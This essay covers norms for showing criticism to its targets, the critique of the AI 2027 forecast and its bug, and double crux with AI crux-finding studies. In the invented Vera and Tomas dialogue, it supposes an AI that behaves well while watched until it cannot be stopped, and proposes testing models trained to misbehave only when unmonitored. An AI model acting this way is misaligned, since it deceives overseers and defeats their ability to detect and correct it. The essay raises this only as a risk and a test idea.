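In *Run Posts By Orgs* (2023), Jeff Kaufman argues for showing an organisation a draft before publishing criticism of it. He was writing for the effective altruism movement, which looks for the most effective ways of doing good and includes many people who work on AI risk. If a critical post appears without warning, he says, the organisation's staff must either drop everything to answer at once, perhaps over a weekend, or answer later, when some readers have already lowered their opinion and most will never see the reply. With a week's notice, they can post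 a considered answer alongside the criticism. Kaufman admits that surprise helps the critic tactically, but he thinks people who share a goal shouldn't be trying to win a fight.

In Kaufman's version, the critic names a publication date and offers a day or two more if the organisation wants it. The critic can refuse repeated requests for delay, and doesn't have to change the draft or argue in private. Kaufman exempts urgent posts, critics who fear retaliation, and people who have had a bad experience with an organisation and want nothing more to do with it.

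Kaufman's model case is a critique of the Happier Lives Institute, a charity evaluator, over its estimate of how much one person's therapy benefits the rest of the household. The critic sent the institute his draft before publishing, and the institute published a detailed reply alongside the critique. Kaufman says this helped outsiders make sense of the dispute. He doesn't say that either party changed its mind.

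Lizka Vaintrob, who worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism, wrote a guide for critics on the Effective Altruism Forum, with template emails. She suggests giving the person criticised a week or two of notice. In the lightest version, the critic sends the draft as a heads-up and says that the draft won't change. In a fuller version, the critic invites factual corrections by a set date and limits the exchange in advance, for example to a single round. A critic who wants to stay anonymous can do all this from a pseudonymous account.

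Her exceptions are similar to Kaufman's, but she usefully adds that the critic can skip the check if the target doesn't share the critic's basic values. For example, somebody who thinks McDonald's shouldn't sell meat doesn't need to consult McDonald's first.

Another variant includes the target's replies in the text. One forum writer promises to fix outright mistakes and statements wrongly attributed to the target before publication. If the target sends a counter-argument that doesn't persuade the writer, the writer puts it in a box next to the passage it answers. The target can have the last word there, though the writer may still respond in the comments.

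These variants protect different people. A heads-up gives the target a fair hearing but doesn't correct the critic's mistakes, while a factual check removes some of them before publication. The reply box helps readers most, because they see the objection and the answer together. That may matter most in arguments over AI risk, where Vera and Tomas are writing largely for people other than each other.

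### What newspapers and journals do

Reporters who plan to accuse someone of wrongdoing normally ask for a response first. They usually describe the allegations without sending the article, and many newsrooms discourage staff from showing a draft to its subjects, who then tend to lobby over tone and emphasis. This practice of asking for a response is called "right of reply", a term that can also mean a legal right to answer after publication, which Brazil's constitution guarantees.

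Max Mosley, a former head of motor racing's governing body, wanted British law to require newspapers to notify people before publishing stories that exposed their private lives, as a tabloid had exposed his. In 2011 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against him, partly because it feared that the requirement would also deter serious reporting. Critics of the forum norm have much the same worry.

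The journal *Nature*, which publishes formal criticism of its papers under the heading "Matters Arising", asks for more than reporters do. A critic must send the full comment to the paper's authors before submitting it, and include the correspondence with the submission. If the editors take the criticism further, they normally invite a reply and publish the two together. *Nature* can require this because critics want space in the journal, and because its editors and referees can judge disputed corrections. Vera can publish her column whenever she likes, and she and Tomas have no one to settle a disagreement about a correction.

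The moderators of the Effective Altruism Forum recommend that critics almost always contact people before posting criticism of their work, but they don't punish anyone for not doing so. They offer to handle the correspondence for critics who would otherwise give up. They don't expect critics to contact people before posting comments, because readers would have moved on by the time a comment had waited a week for approval.

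That exemption is sensible, because people don't share drafts of quick remarks before posting them, but it covers many of the misunderstandings. LeCun and Hassabis argued about general intelligence on X, and many of the people who misread Barnett did so in replies to his post.

### Delay, pressure and critiques nobody publishes

Kaufman concedes that the community will lose a few good posts under his norm. Some people write in one sitting and publish at once, as he did with his own post, and if they have to wait a week they may never write the piece. He still thinks the norm is worthwhile because rushed replies are stressful to write and worse to read, but he has no figures for the posts lost or for the benefits.

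The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight argues against such a norm in *Arguing Without Warning*, partly because anything that makes criticism harder will produce less of it. Dynomight also argues that people should clear up misunderstandings in public. If Vera misread Tomas, some of her readers probably did too, and they will go on misreading him if she quietly deletes her mistake. Vaintrob partly answers this by suggesting that a critic whose complaint proves unfounded can publish that as a finding: "I thought X was happening, but it turns out to be Y." Few writers will enjoy doing so, and a critic who removes one bad example from a long post is unlikely to announce it.

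An exception for critics who would otherwise stay silent is also hard to use. A critic who invokes it has to say publicly that having to send an email would have stopped them from writing, which sounds lazy or timid. So a practice that its supporters call optional can become an expectation, and the discussion under a critique then turns to whether the critic behaved properly. One forum user described this as a "death-by-a-thousand-cuts" problem, because even critics who follow most of the advice can expect complaints about the rest.

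Fear of the target is a more serious obstacle. A critic may depend on the organisation for a grant, a job or a reference. A member of the team that runs LessWrong recalled finishing a university problem set and then failing to hand it in, because facing professors who seemed hostile was too unpleasant. People who feel mistreated by an organisation may likewise say nothing if they must contact it first. Careless handling of a draft can also do harm. One critic described a case in which an organisation promised confidentiality and then, apparently by mistake, forwarded the draft to the person the author wanted to keep it from.

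The same LessWrong team member also argued that people can trust an organisation's good reputation only if they would have heard any bad news. As an invented example, suppose one organisation in five has a serious problem and critics who can publish freely expose 60% of those problems. An organisation that nobody has exposed then has a 9% chance of having one. If a norm of showing drafts to the organisation first deters a quarter of the critics, so that they expose only 45%, the chance rises to 12%. This example leaves out the benefit of showing drafts, which is that fewer sound organisations face false accusations. However, readers can't see an unpublished critique the way they can see a false accusation that someone has rebutted.

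Checking a draft with its target can also take too much time. Vaintrob knows of several critics whose targets drew them into long exchanges, and she suspects this sometimes stops people from posting at all. A fixed date and a limit on replies prevent most of these problems, but the organisation can still complain afterwards that the critic ignored evidence it had supplied.

Some of the burden comes from leaving the check until last. A critic who has spent thirty hours on a polished draft will not welcome new facts. One forum user would prefer organisations to be available earlier, while the critic is still researching. That would prevent more mistakes, but staff would spend time on people whose criticisms are poor or who were never going to write anything.

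### Public arguments and private conduct

Much of this quarrel comes from treating criticism of published arguments and criticism of conduct alike. When Vera attacks an argument that Tomas has published, she and her readers can read the same text he can. When she attacks the way a laboratory handled an internal safety complaint, its managers have information she can't look up, such as emails, dates and reasons. Vaintrob draws this distinction herself and thinks a check is especially useful when the critic lacks such information.

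Kaufman had in mind a post that asked on what basis the charity Founders Pledge had given $1.6 million from its climate fund to a consultancy. The post read like an exposé of corruption. The charity answered quickly, and by Kaufman's account, the post's writer agreed that many readers would otherwise have wrongly changed their views. A week's notice to the charity would have prevented the false impression without hiding anything.

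Critics also have the most to fear when they write about private conduct. An organisation can do little to a stranger who disputes a published forecast, but it may be able to hurt a former employee who describes how it treated her. The case for showing the draft depends partly on how the critic learned of the conduct. A former employee reporting what she saw takes a bigger risk by showing the draft and has less to learn from doing so, while an outsider relying on second-hand accounts has good reason to ask before publishing.

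Some criticism falls between the two. If a critic redoes a charity evaluator's published calculation and gets a worse result, the calculation is public, but the charity could lose its funding. Even when an argument is wholly public, what its author meant by it is still private. Barnett could read everything MIRI had published about human values and still get into a dispute over what its authors had meant.

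### What happens when critics ask

One forum writer who had been wary of the norm counted the responses when sending round a draft that mentioned many people and organisations. The writer tried 14 contacts: 12 email addresses, one private message on Facebook and one open call for information. Ten had replied by the start of the next day, more than half of those within a few hours. Only three organisations had not answered when the post went up a week later, and the post was negative about just one of them.

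Because of the replies, the writer removed at least two examples and clarified two others. The replies also supplied information that improved the post. A small drawback was that one person became anxious on finding the paragraph about them full of notes for unfinished work. The notes were there only because the writer had put less effort into the positive passages. The writer found the process easier than expected.

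This is one post by one person, who thought the replies came unusually fast because nobody had more than a few paragraphs to read. It doesn't show how an organisation would respond to ten hostile pages. It shows that a check can correct errors with little effort, since this one kept two examples out of print. It doesn't show whether anyone changed their mind on the questions the post was about.

Scientists have done larger studies of a related practice, consulting the original authors before repeating their experiment. When psychologists fail to reproduce a result, the original authors often object that the new team did the experiment wrong and should have consulted them. In 2014 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman proposed that replicators should be expected to consult the original authors in good faith. If consultation fixes faulty methods, replications designed with expert advice should succeed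 more often.

*Many Labs 5*, published in 2020 by Charles Ebersole and many colleagues, tested this. The team took ten earlier replications whose designs had worried the original authors before data collection. Only one of the ten had produced a statistically significant result. The team revised the procedures, had experts formally peer-review them, and then ran the old and revised versions side by side. Each study took place in several laboratories, typically with more than a thousand participants in total.

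The revisions made almost no difference. The median effect size (where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one) was 0.37 in the original studies, 0.04 in replications with the old procedures and 0.05 in those with the revised ones. *Many Labs 4*, published in 2022, tested more directly whether involving the original authors helps, using a well-known experiment on how reminders of death affect people's attitudes. The result was inconclusive because the effect did not appear with or without the authors' help.

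*Many Labs 5* has a similar limitation. If the original effects were close to zero, no advice could have made them replicate, so the study can't show that expert advice is useless in general. It does suggest that "you should have consulted us" is a weak reason for dismissing a failed replication. It is much less relevant to whether Vera should email Tomas. The replicators wanted to know whether an effect was real, whereas Vera needs to know what Tomas believes, and he has information about that which she lacks.

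### The critique of the AI 2027 timelines model

The best-documented case about AI involved both a check before publication and a long public reply. The AI 2027 scenario came out in April 2025, together with a forecast of when an AI company would have a "superhuman coder", a system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply. In June, a computational physicist writing as titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the forecast, had checked the critique for factual errors before publication, and titotal told readers that Lifland still disagreed on method and philosophy.

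The correspondence before publication led to several corrections, mostly in the forecasters' work. Titotal noticed that one of the scenario's authors had shared a mislabelled graph, which was then corrected. Lifland agreed to explain more clearly that some numbers were the forecasters' own judgements, not the output of a fitted curve. He also agreed to drop an argument for accelerating progress after titotal showed that it supported the opposite conclusion.

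The argument was that companies now release models sooner after finishing them. Suppose a company finishes one model and releases it seven months later. It finishes the next model 18 months after the first and releases that one within a month. The two releases are then at most 12 months apart, so progress looks faster than it was.

The check missed other things, including a factual error about a public document. The published critique wrongly accused the forecasters of leaving a parameter out of their write-up, and titotal retracted the charge and apologised only after the forecasters pointed out the mistake. Such a check is supposed to catch errors like this, but the critique was nearly as long as the write-up it criticised, and a busy man reading it as a favour could easily overlook a sentence.

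The check also failed to identify the most consequential mistake in the model itself. The forecasters assumed that AI tools already made AI research about 1.1 times as fast, and that the speed-up would reach 8.5 times when the superhuman coder arrived. The program had to fill in the values between. If *x* runs from 0 at the start of the simulation to 1 at the superhuman coder, the published code calculated the speed-up as

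$$v(x) = 1.1^{\,1-x} \times 8.5^{\,x}$$

which gives 3.06 at the halfway point. Lifland had meant to apply this method only to the part of the speed-up above 1:

$$v(x) = 1 + 0.1^{\,1-x} \times 7.5^{\,x}$$

which gives 1.87. With the wrong formula, simulated research went too fast in the middle, so the superhuman coder arrived too early.

Titotal exposed the problem by running the model backwards in time, which the forecasters hadn't done. A quarter of the way back, at *x* = −0.25, the first formula gives 0.66, which would mean that AI tools had once slowed researchers to two-thirds of their unaided speed. The intended formula gives 1.03. Anyone with the code could have found the absurd result, but only Lifland could say that the formula was a mistake rather than a deliberate choice. In the published critique, titotal was still guessing what had gone wrong.

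The forecasters' first public answer didn't settle it either. They thanked titotal and promised a $500 bounty, but said they hadn't had time to look closely at that part of the critique and that nothing in it would significantly move their overall median. They later withdrew the claim about the median.

Their full reply appeared on AI Futures Notes about six months after the critique. They reported that fixing this bug alone moved the median date for the superhuman coder back by about nine months. Another critic, Peter Johnson, also received $500. In the simpler of the forecast's two models, with Lifland's parameters, all the changes that Johnson and titotal prompted, plus some smaller ones by the authors, moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

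The nine months come from correcting an error so that the program did what its author had intended. The correction leaves open whether his assumptions about AI were right, and it would be wrong to say that the forecasters adopted titotal's view. It would also be wrong to credit titotal with the whole 27 months, or the check with the nine.

Ordinary review before publication had not found the problem either. In the LessWrong comments on *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, one of the forecasters said the team had sent the timelines write-up to the dozens of people who received the later drafts of the scenario, but almost none of them seemed to have looked at it. A few people did review the forecast specifically, but mainly to estimate its parameters, and nobody raised titotal's criticisms. Titotal, an outsider who distrusted the result, had been content to ignore the scenario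 until a video about it reached millions of views, and then checked the forecast.

### What the forecasters rejected

The forecasters rejected most of the critique, including its attack on the model's faster-than-exponential curve. If each doubling of the time horizon is 10% easier than the last, the first takes 4.5 months and the underlying pace of progress is constant, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting value. As titotal pointed out, an AI that could manage only 15-nanosecond tasks would reach an infinite horizon on the same day as one that could manage 15-minute tasks.

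The reply was that nobody should change the starting horizon on its own. If doublings get easier as AI improves, a much weaker AI's first doubling would also take longer, so the whole curve should move to the right. That answers the nanosecond example, but it also shows how much depends on the 10%, which the forecasters chose without much investigation.

Lifland later estimated how much easier long tasks become, without looking at what his answers would imply for the curve. One comparison gave 7% per doubling and another gave 30%, which would change the 45 months to 64 months and 15 months respectively. He calls these estimates rough intuitions and says he remains highly uncertain about the curve. But he now wants more weight on accelerating growth, which moves him away from titotal's position on this question.

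The forecasters conceded more about a graph they had used to publicise the scenario. Titotal showed that it didn't come from their model. They agreed that they should have used a real run of the model or labelled the curve more clearly, and they apologised. They also reported another bug in the graph, which they had found themselves. They still thought titotal overstated the problem with the graph, because it showed faster progress in 2025 than the model's central run did. New AI systems that matched the graph's curve were therefore ahead of the model's central forecast.

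### The quarrel over the word "bad"

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thanked titotal for giving the forecasters a chance to respond and for sharing the code. In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* he called the substance excellent but objected to "bad" in the title, since readers would have known without it that titotal strongly disagreed. He quoted Neel Nanda, an AI researcher, who argued that titotal had already dealt with the forecasters in private and was now addressing everyone else, many of whom would read only the title. Nanda thought titotal wanted to tell them that the model didn't deserve its prestige, and that gentler wording wouldn't have done so. Mowshowitz replied that this was true if the aim was to lower the forecast's status, but that he would have hoped for a different aim.

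Nanda's defence shows a limit of pre-publication checks. A check gives the person criticised a chance to correct facts, but the title is for the audience, and Kaufman's version of the norm leaves the title entirely to the critic.

In the LessWrong comments, one reader accused Mowshowitz of a double standard, because AI 2027 had promoted its forecast with gripping fiction and a publicity campaign. Another thought that a title like "AI 2027's Graphs Are Made Up And Unjustified" would have been better than "bad", because it sounds harsher but makes a claim that people can check. Others pointed out that the critique covered far more than graphs. After some discussion of how other writers title their posts, the reader who had complained of a double standard wrote that the exchange "did change my mind somewhat", referring to etiquette rather than the date of the superhuman coder.

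The forecasters took up the word too. They accepted that their model had important limitations and a few outright errors, but denied that these added up to "bad", since mistakes of this size are normal in a young field. Chalmers's test helps here. Without "bad", the two sides can consider these sentences:

1. The published code contained a mistake that moved the median date by about nine months.
2. The case for accelerating growth was poorly developed when the forecast came out.
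3. People should give a model like this some weight when they plan their lives.

The forecasters accept the first two, so the dispute is over the third. Titotal wants a model to have strong theoretical support or a good record of matching data before anyone bases decisions on it, and thinks precise yearly forecasts make people overconfident. Lifland answers that people can't avoid forecasting. Someone deciding whether to attend law school is betting on how soon AI will be able to do a lawyer's work, whether or not they write down a probability, and he would rather they used a flawed model along with their intuition than intuition alone.

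Titotal and the forecasters both recommend plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty, though the forecasters add that such plans must allow for AI arriving soon. They disagree about whether a weak model improves on unaided judgement or merely gives it false precision. Lifland says his explicit models seem far better to him than his earlier guesses, but he is judging his own work. Somebody could test this by comparing forecasts made with and without explicit models on questions that have since resolved.

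## Does looking together for the belief that would change both minds settle a dispute?

Titotal and the AI 2027 forecasters were left with a testable question. Double crux is a procedure for finding such a question in a few hours of conversation. The Center for Applied Rationality, a Californian non-profit that runs reasoning workshops, developed it, and Duncan Sabien, one of its instructors, described it on the forum LessWrong in January 2017.

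Sabien, in *Double Crux*, the version in the centre's handbook, begins with how people usually argue. Someone who wants to win conceals what their own position depends on, perhaps by burying it among eleven supporting points, and attacks wherever they guess the other side is weak. They spend most of their effort on the mind they know less about. In double crux, both people look for what would change their own minds and say it aloud. The handbook gives five steps:

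1. Find a disagreement. Two people who think a claim 60% and 90% likely already have one.
2. Make it specific, by defining terms and picking a test case, if possible a choice between actions.
3. Look for a double crux. The two can list their own cruxes separately and compare lists, or search together, each saying what it would take to make them stop believing something.
4. Imagine each possible answer to the shared crux, and notice any reluctance to accept what would follow from it.
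5. Repeat the search on the crux itself, ideally until you reach something you can look up or test.

By the handbook's standard, two people succeed once they accept the same if-then statements, even if nobody has checked the facts. In Sabien's example, both sides of an argument about school uniforms agree that schools should have uniforms if they prevent bullying and shouldn't if they don't. They still disagree about uniforms, but they know what evidence would settle the argument.

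If A is the disputed claim and B the double crux, both people accept that

$$B \Rightarrow A \quad \text{and} \quad \neg B \Rightarrow \neg A$$

Taken literally, this makes A and B equivalent, and one reader of the 2017 post asked how an equivalent statement could explain anything. B helps because it is easier to check than A. Researchers can count bullying incidents more easily than they can settle what schools should do. The equivalence also holds only given the two people's other beliefs.

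In the strict form, giving up B would mean giving up A, so A can't be more probable than B. Anyone who is surer of A than of B hasn't found a strict crux. Tomas is 99% sure that AI won't cause an existential catastrophe, but suppose he is only 95% sure that operators will always be able to switch off a system that misbehaves. He must then think people would probably survive even if operators couldn't switch it off, so his belief about the switch isn't a strict crux.

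In practice people use a looser version, in which being a crux is a matter of degree. A belief whose loss would take you from 90% to 10% is more of a crux than one whose loss would take you from 90% to 60%. In probabilities,

$$P(A) = P(A \mid B)\,P(B) + P(A \mid \neg B)\,\bigl(1 - P(B)\bigr)$$

and B is a crux for you to the extent that P(A | B) and P(A | ¬B) differ. A useful double crux needs a large difference for both people, who must also disagree about P(B) itself.

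### An invented example

In this invented conversation, Vera and Tomas discuss with a facilitator how likely AI is to drive humanity extinct by 2100. Vera says 20% and Tomas says 1%. The facilitator uses the four moves recommended in *The Basic Double Crux pattern* by Eli Tyre, who taught double crux at the centre more than anyone else. The facilitator restates one person's point until that person agrees with the wording, asks that person whether the point is a crux for them, and then asks the other person whether they believe it and whether it is a crux for them too.

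Tomas goes first. He says we can always pull the plug, and after some work on the wording he accepts "operators will always be able to switch off a system that misbehaves". It is a crux for him, because if he learned it was false he would raise his estimate from 1% to 15%. Vera thinks it only 60% likely, so they disagree about it. But when the facilitator asks what her estimate would be if she became certain it was true, she answers 18%. She doesn't expect anyone to press the switch, because she thinks a dangerous system would behave well until it was too late to stop it.

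The off switch is therefore a crux for Tomas alone. If they had spent the afternoon on it, he might have won the argument and still moved her by only two points.

Vera's explanation suggests another candidate, and this one is a crux for both of them: "Before AI becomes dangerous, tests will reliably expose a system that behaves well only when somebody is watching." Vera gives this a 30% chance of being true, and her estimate of the risk would drop to 6% if she were sure of it. Tomas gives it 80%. He had not thought about it much, but he sees that operators who can't recognise a bad system won't know when to use their switch, and he says his estimate of the risk would go to 4% if the tests were going to fail.

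| Candidate | Person | Chance it is true | Extinction risk if true | Extinction risk if false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The off switch will always work | Tomas | 95% | 0.25% | 15% |
| The off switch will always work | Vera | 60% | 18% | 23% |
| Tests will expose hidden misbehaviour | Tomas | 80% | 0.25% | 4% |
| Tests will expose hidden misbehaviour | Vera | 30% | 6% | 26% |

Nobody can look up how well future tests will work, so Tomas and Vera search again and settle on an experiment. One team will train ten models, including five trained to misbehave only when they detect no monitoring, and another team will have a month to identify those five. Tomas writes down beforehand that he will lower his 80% to 60% if the testers find fewer than three. Vera writes that she will raise her 30% to 50% if they find all five without a false alarm.

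Suppose the testers find two. Tomas keeps his word and raises his probability of extinction from 1% to 1.75%. Vera, who expected roughly this result, lowers her confidence in the tests to 25%, which raises her own probability of extinction from 20% to 21%.

By the handbook's standard, the conversation went very well. Each now understands what the other's view depends on, they agreed on a test, and both updated. They are also a quarter of a point further apart than when they started. Even if they knew for certain that the tests would fail, she would say 26% and he would say 4%, so much of their disagreement must come from something else. (A later eight-week study of sceptics and worried experts tried to measure how much of such a gap each crux would close.)

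A pair can also find a double crux that doesn't help them settle the dispute. One person who tried Tyre's pattern on whether advertising does more harm than good arrived at the crux "how bad are the bad parts of advertising?", which restates the original question. Another reader pointed out that asking "would you change your mind?" can pick out a belief that somebody adopted only because of their conclusion.

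### Beliefs that rest on many reasons

The main objection to double crux, posted on LessWrong in October 2017, is that a reasonable person's belief about a difficult question usually rests on many considerations of modest weight, so refuting any one of them leaves the belief more or less intact. If so, single cruxes should be rare, and shared ones much rarer.

Suppose Vera has ten independent and equally strong reasons for alarm, and without them she would say 1%, as Tomas does. Each reason then multiplies her odds by about 1.38. If Tomas completely refuted one, her estimate would fall from 20% to about 15%. He would have to refute all ten to bring her down to his 1%, and she could truthfully tell him that none of them was a crux.

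Resolving a crux can also change one side's mind more than the other's. The critic had a bet with the researcher Carl Shulman about whether MIRI was doing good research. The critic expected to think much better of MIRI if he lost, but he saw no reason for Shulman to think much worse of it if Shulman lost, since Shulman's good opinion might rest on other evidence.

He went further and argued that finding a crux should worry you. If experts spread their confidence over many considerations and yours rests on one, you have probably given it too much weight. Two people who share this mistake will find a double crux, settle it, and agree on an answer that ignores the other considerations. He recommended what he had seen very good philosophers do. They name the considerations that influence them most, rank them by how much each could shift the conclusion and how open each person is to persuasion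 on it, and discuss them in that order, moving on when the next one looks more promising.

Sabien replied that most people don't weigh twenty pieces of evidence. He said they believe something mainly for one reason and collect the others afterwards, so a crux often outweighs the rest of a long list. He accepted that people who reason more carefully would get less out of the technique. This concession weakens his reply when it comes to AI risk, because the people who argue about it in public have often been thinking about it for years.

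In *Some things I think about Double Crux and related topics*, Tyre replies with a case in which fifty considerations bear on a question, and nearly all of them point one way for Alice and the other way for Bob. If the considerations were independent and each were equally likely to point either way, the chance of forty or more favouring Alice's conclusion would be about one in 84,000. So they probably aren't independent, and some underlying belief makes Alice read most of them one way and Bob the other. Tyre says that this "generating belief" is the crux.

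He gave an example in a comment on the critique. You may have many reasons to think that falling objects accelerate at 9.8 metres per second squared, including textbooks and school experiments. If you discovered that you were standing on the Moon, those reasons would still be good but would no longer matter. Sceptics' distrust of long theoretical arguments could have the same effect in the AI dispute. Tomas might find no fault with any of Vera's ten reasons and still discount them all at once.

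Tyre's argument makes it likely that such disagreements have a common source, but it doesn't show that the source is a belief, let alone one that an experiment could settle. The source could be temperament, loyalty to colleagues, or a salary from an AI company. Tyre thinks incentives strongly influence what people believe, and says this makes him less optimistic about tools like double crux.

In practice, Tyre and the critic disagree less than they seem to. Tyre says conjunctive cruxes are common, meaning that someone would change their mind only if they gave up two beliefs together. He sometimes sets double crux aside, writes all the main considerations on paper and takes the two people through them one at a time, which is similar to what the philosophers the critic describes do. He says this needs a firm facilitator, because people will jump to another consideration unless they can see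 that nobody has forgotten it.

### Which part of the procedure helps?

Several readers of the 2017 post suspected that the crux itself contributed little. The conversations might have been better simply because people who agree to look for a crux have stopped trying to win and started asking what the other person thinks. The critic went further, arguing that if the benefit comes from curiosity and a willingness to be wrong, the centre should teach those, and the search for a crux is unnecessary.

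Sabien largely accepted the description but rejected the conclusion. In his experience, telling people to be open-minded doesn't make them so, but giving them cruxes to look for does. He compared this to an experiment on breathing, in which people breathe oddly if they know their breathing is being measured, so it is better to give them arithmetic to do.

Tyre instead attributes about 60% of the technique's power to making claims specific, and estimates that about half of disagreements disappear at that step. Those would be verbal disputes, or close to it, so Chalmers's method of elimination should resolve them too. Tyre also doesn't endorse following the handbook's five steps in order. He says people seldom find double cruxes by comparing private lists, and more often find them when one person makes a point and the other checks whether it would change their own mind.

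All three explanations could be partly right. To separate them, somebody would have to teach the ingredients to different groups and compare the results.

### Testimony and a handout

The centre once tried something like this at a workshop. Tyre and a colleague taught half the participants double crux, while Sabien talked with the other half about how truth-seeking conversations go wrong. Sabien reported that the double-crux half later did noticeably better at resolving disagreements, but he gave no figures and didn't say who had judged the conversations. He also pointed out that only the double-crux half had been told to turn their disagreements into concrete predictions, and that this instruction alone might explain the difference.

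No controlled trial of double crux between people appears to have been published. The handbook says that the technique "has yet to receive formal study". Most of the evidence is testimony from the people who taught it. Tyre recalls double crux resolving some disputes completely, but most of those he remembers were between members of the centre's staff, who knew the technique better than anyone. He also judged that people who attended his full-day sessions became much more skilled. He based this partly on how many conversations they had resolved, but he didn't give the number.

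The one set of numbers comes from the centre's workshops, where participants paired off, picked a topic on which they disagreed, and tried double crux for about 20 minutes with instructors nearby. Afterwards, 124 of them filled in a handout. Of these, 49% said they had found a double crux, and on average they rated the value of the conversation 7.8 out of 10.

The detailed ratings give less support for looking for a crux. People who found one rated the conversation 8.1, and people who didn't rated it 7.6. People who had easily found something to disagree about gave 8.1, while those who had struggled gave 7.1. So the rating depended about twice as much on having a real disagreement as on finding its crux. The critic compared this evidence to the testimonials a chiropractor could produce. The handout had no question about whether anyone had changed their mind, and people who have paid to attend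 a workshop tend to speak well of it.

Sabien thought outsiders were too quick to ignore several hundred people who had learned the technique in person. He offered to do an on-the-record double crux with any sceptic, and said nobody had accepted. The critic declined, arguing that one more person's experience, even his own, shouldn't count for much.

In their exchange, though, the two came close to finding a double crux about the technique itself. The critic thought its value depended heavily on how often people who disagree share a crux, and Sabien agreed that this could change his mind. He would value the technique highly if people could find a shared crux in 40% to 70% of disagreements, and would lean towards giving it up if the figure were 10% to 25%.

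The handout's 49% is in Sabien's favourable range, but the critic had a reason not to accept it, because people may call a merely strong argument a crux. He proposed asking trained people for their probabilities in a belief and in its supposed crux. He offered five-to-one odds that in more than a quarter of cases they would be surer of the belief than of the crux, which a strict crux doesn't allow. This would have been an easy test of something both of them considered important, but neither reported running it.

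### Trying it in public

Even the people who teach double crux recommend it for situations quite unlike a public quarrel over AI. Tyre's ideal case is two people with strong intuitions who have to make a real decision together. Dan, another member of the centre's staff, gives examples such as two founders choosing what their start-up should work on, or two housemates deciding whether to have music at their dinner party. In his examples, neither person has yet worked out the reasons for their view in detail, and each is among the other's best sources of information. Two managers who must agree on whether to release an AI model would fit this description fairly well. But Vera and Tomas don't have to decide anything together, and each could learn more about AI from the technical literature than from the other.

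In *Musings on Double Crux (and "Productive Disagreement")*, Raemon asks why double crux had hardly spread beyond people close to the centre. He lists several dozen skills it seems to require, from noticing your own defensiveness to letting the other person back down without losing face, and both people need most of them. It troubles him that people he respects could leave a dispute unresolved for years, as the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky did, though he suspects those two disagreed even about how to evaluate the evidence.

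Some attempts turn into philosophical discussions. One of Raemon's readers twice tried to discuss a practical question by double crux and ended up discussing how to add up different people's welfare, although both parties were utilitarians. Others replied that this was a success, because the pair had found out where they really differed. That helps the pair understand their disagreement, but it wouldn't help anybody who needed an answer to the practical question.

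A more basic difficulty is that many people won't entertain the hypothetical. In Tyre's teaching example, a facilitator asks a tea drinker what she would do if tea caused cancer, and she calmly says she would give it up. A reader replied that in real conversations, people asked to suppose that vaccines cause autism answer that vaccines don't cause autism. The reader expected the same kind of answer from people asked to suppose that AGI would cause human extinction. Tyre agreed that some people can't entertain such hypotheticals and that it gets harder as tempers rise. He sets aside at least four hours to facilitate a real dispute, and spends most of that time dealing with people's defensiveness and translating what each of them says.

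Looking for such a belief is harder in front of an audience. Saying "if that were true, I would change my mind" can sound to a casual listener like a partial admission that it is true. If Tomas told a newspaper's readers what would move his estimate to 15%, the number would probably end up in a headline. People who change their minds in public also give their opponents something to quote against them.

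The audience may not gain much either. The writer Sarah Constantin held a double crux in front of spectators about the intellectual output of the LessWrong community. One spectator found it an excellent demonstration and said that most of their understanding of the technique came from watching it. Another noticed that neither participant represented them, and that the two could have changed each other's minds without discussing anything this spectator considered relevant. The critic read Constantin's published summary and couldn't find a double crux in it.

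Raemon suggests that people whose public argument has turned sour should continue it in private, then publish a short, jointly approved statement of what they agreed on or worked out. That would let them speak freely and still inform readers, though readers would have to trust that the statement describes the conversation fairly. In 2025, a workshop for AI writers from two opposed groups tried a related approach by searching for disagreements about the near future.

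### AI tools that look for cruxes

Good facilitators are scarce, and since 2024 developers have tried using language models in their place. The Double Crux Bot came out in January 2024 for the chat services Slack and Discord. Two people who disagreed could summon it to question them about their reasons until a shared crux emerged. *Announcing the Double Crux Bot* recommends it for people who are building something together, but warns that it is less useful for personal values and for deeply technical or highly abstract topics. These make up a good part of the argument about AI risk. The announcement reports no measurements of whether the bot helped anyone. The developers shut down the hosted version in May 2025, but the code is still available.

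Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this method in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, using only AI models as participants. They collected 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which two strong models disagreed and one of them was right. In one condition, each model defended its own answer for five rounds, as in a formal debate. In the other, adapted from double crux, the models looked for the crux in each round, and either could adopt the other's answer. A weaker model then read the exchange and chose an answer.

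The weaker models chose correctly 62.1% of the time after the search for cruxes, 49.2% after a debate, and 19.6% without any help. When they read separate arguments from the two strong models, which never interacted, they were right 57.0% of the time. Most of the 12.9-point advantage over debate therefore comes from debate doing worse than separate arguments, and searching for the crux added about five points to what the weaker models achieved by reading both sides. A judge that knew which model in each pair was stronger and always sided with it would have scored 64.6%.

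The pairs reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and the judge almost always accepted what they agreed on. Since the judge was wrong so often, more than a third of those agreements must have been on the wrong answer. One of the models, GPT-4o, changed its answer in 86% of its recorded moves, going from wrong to right in 50% and from right to wrong in 36%. If a person changed their mind that readily in a double crux, you would learn very little from having convinced them.

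These questions also had known answers, unlike "will AI drive humanity extinct?" For human disputes about AI, the study mainly shows that two cooperative parties can easily agree without being right.

In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model can predict what its own conclusions will depend on. They had models forecast 59 college basketball games and 15 other events, many times each. A question counted as a crux if the forecasts disagreed on it and the answer could have changed the conclusion. They also asked a model to name the cruxes before it had seen any of the forecasts.

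The researchers pooled the two lists, grouped the questions that meant the same thing, and counted the groups that contained questions from both lists. For basketball, 13.4% of the groups did, compared with 39.2% when the researchers shuffled the labels at random. For the other events, 39.9% did, compared with 70.9% after shuffling. Both results were below chance, which means that the model was systematically naming the wrong kind of question. Before the game between Iowa State and Kentucky, for example, it asked whether free throws would be decisive, while the forecasts split over questions such as whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game.

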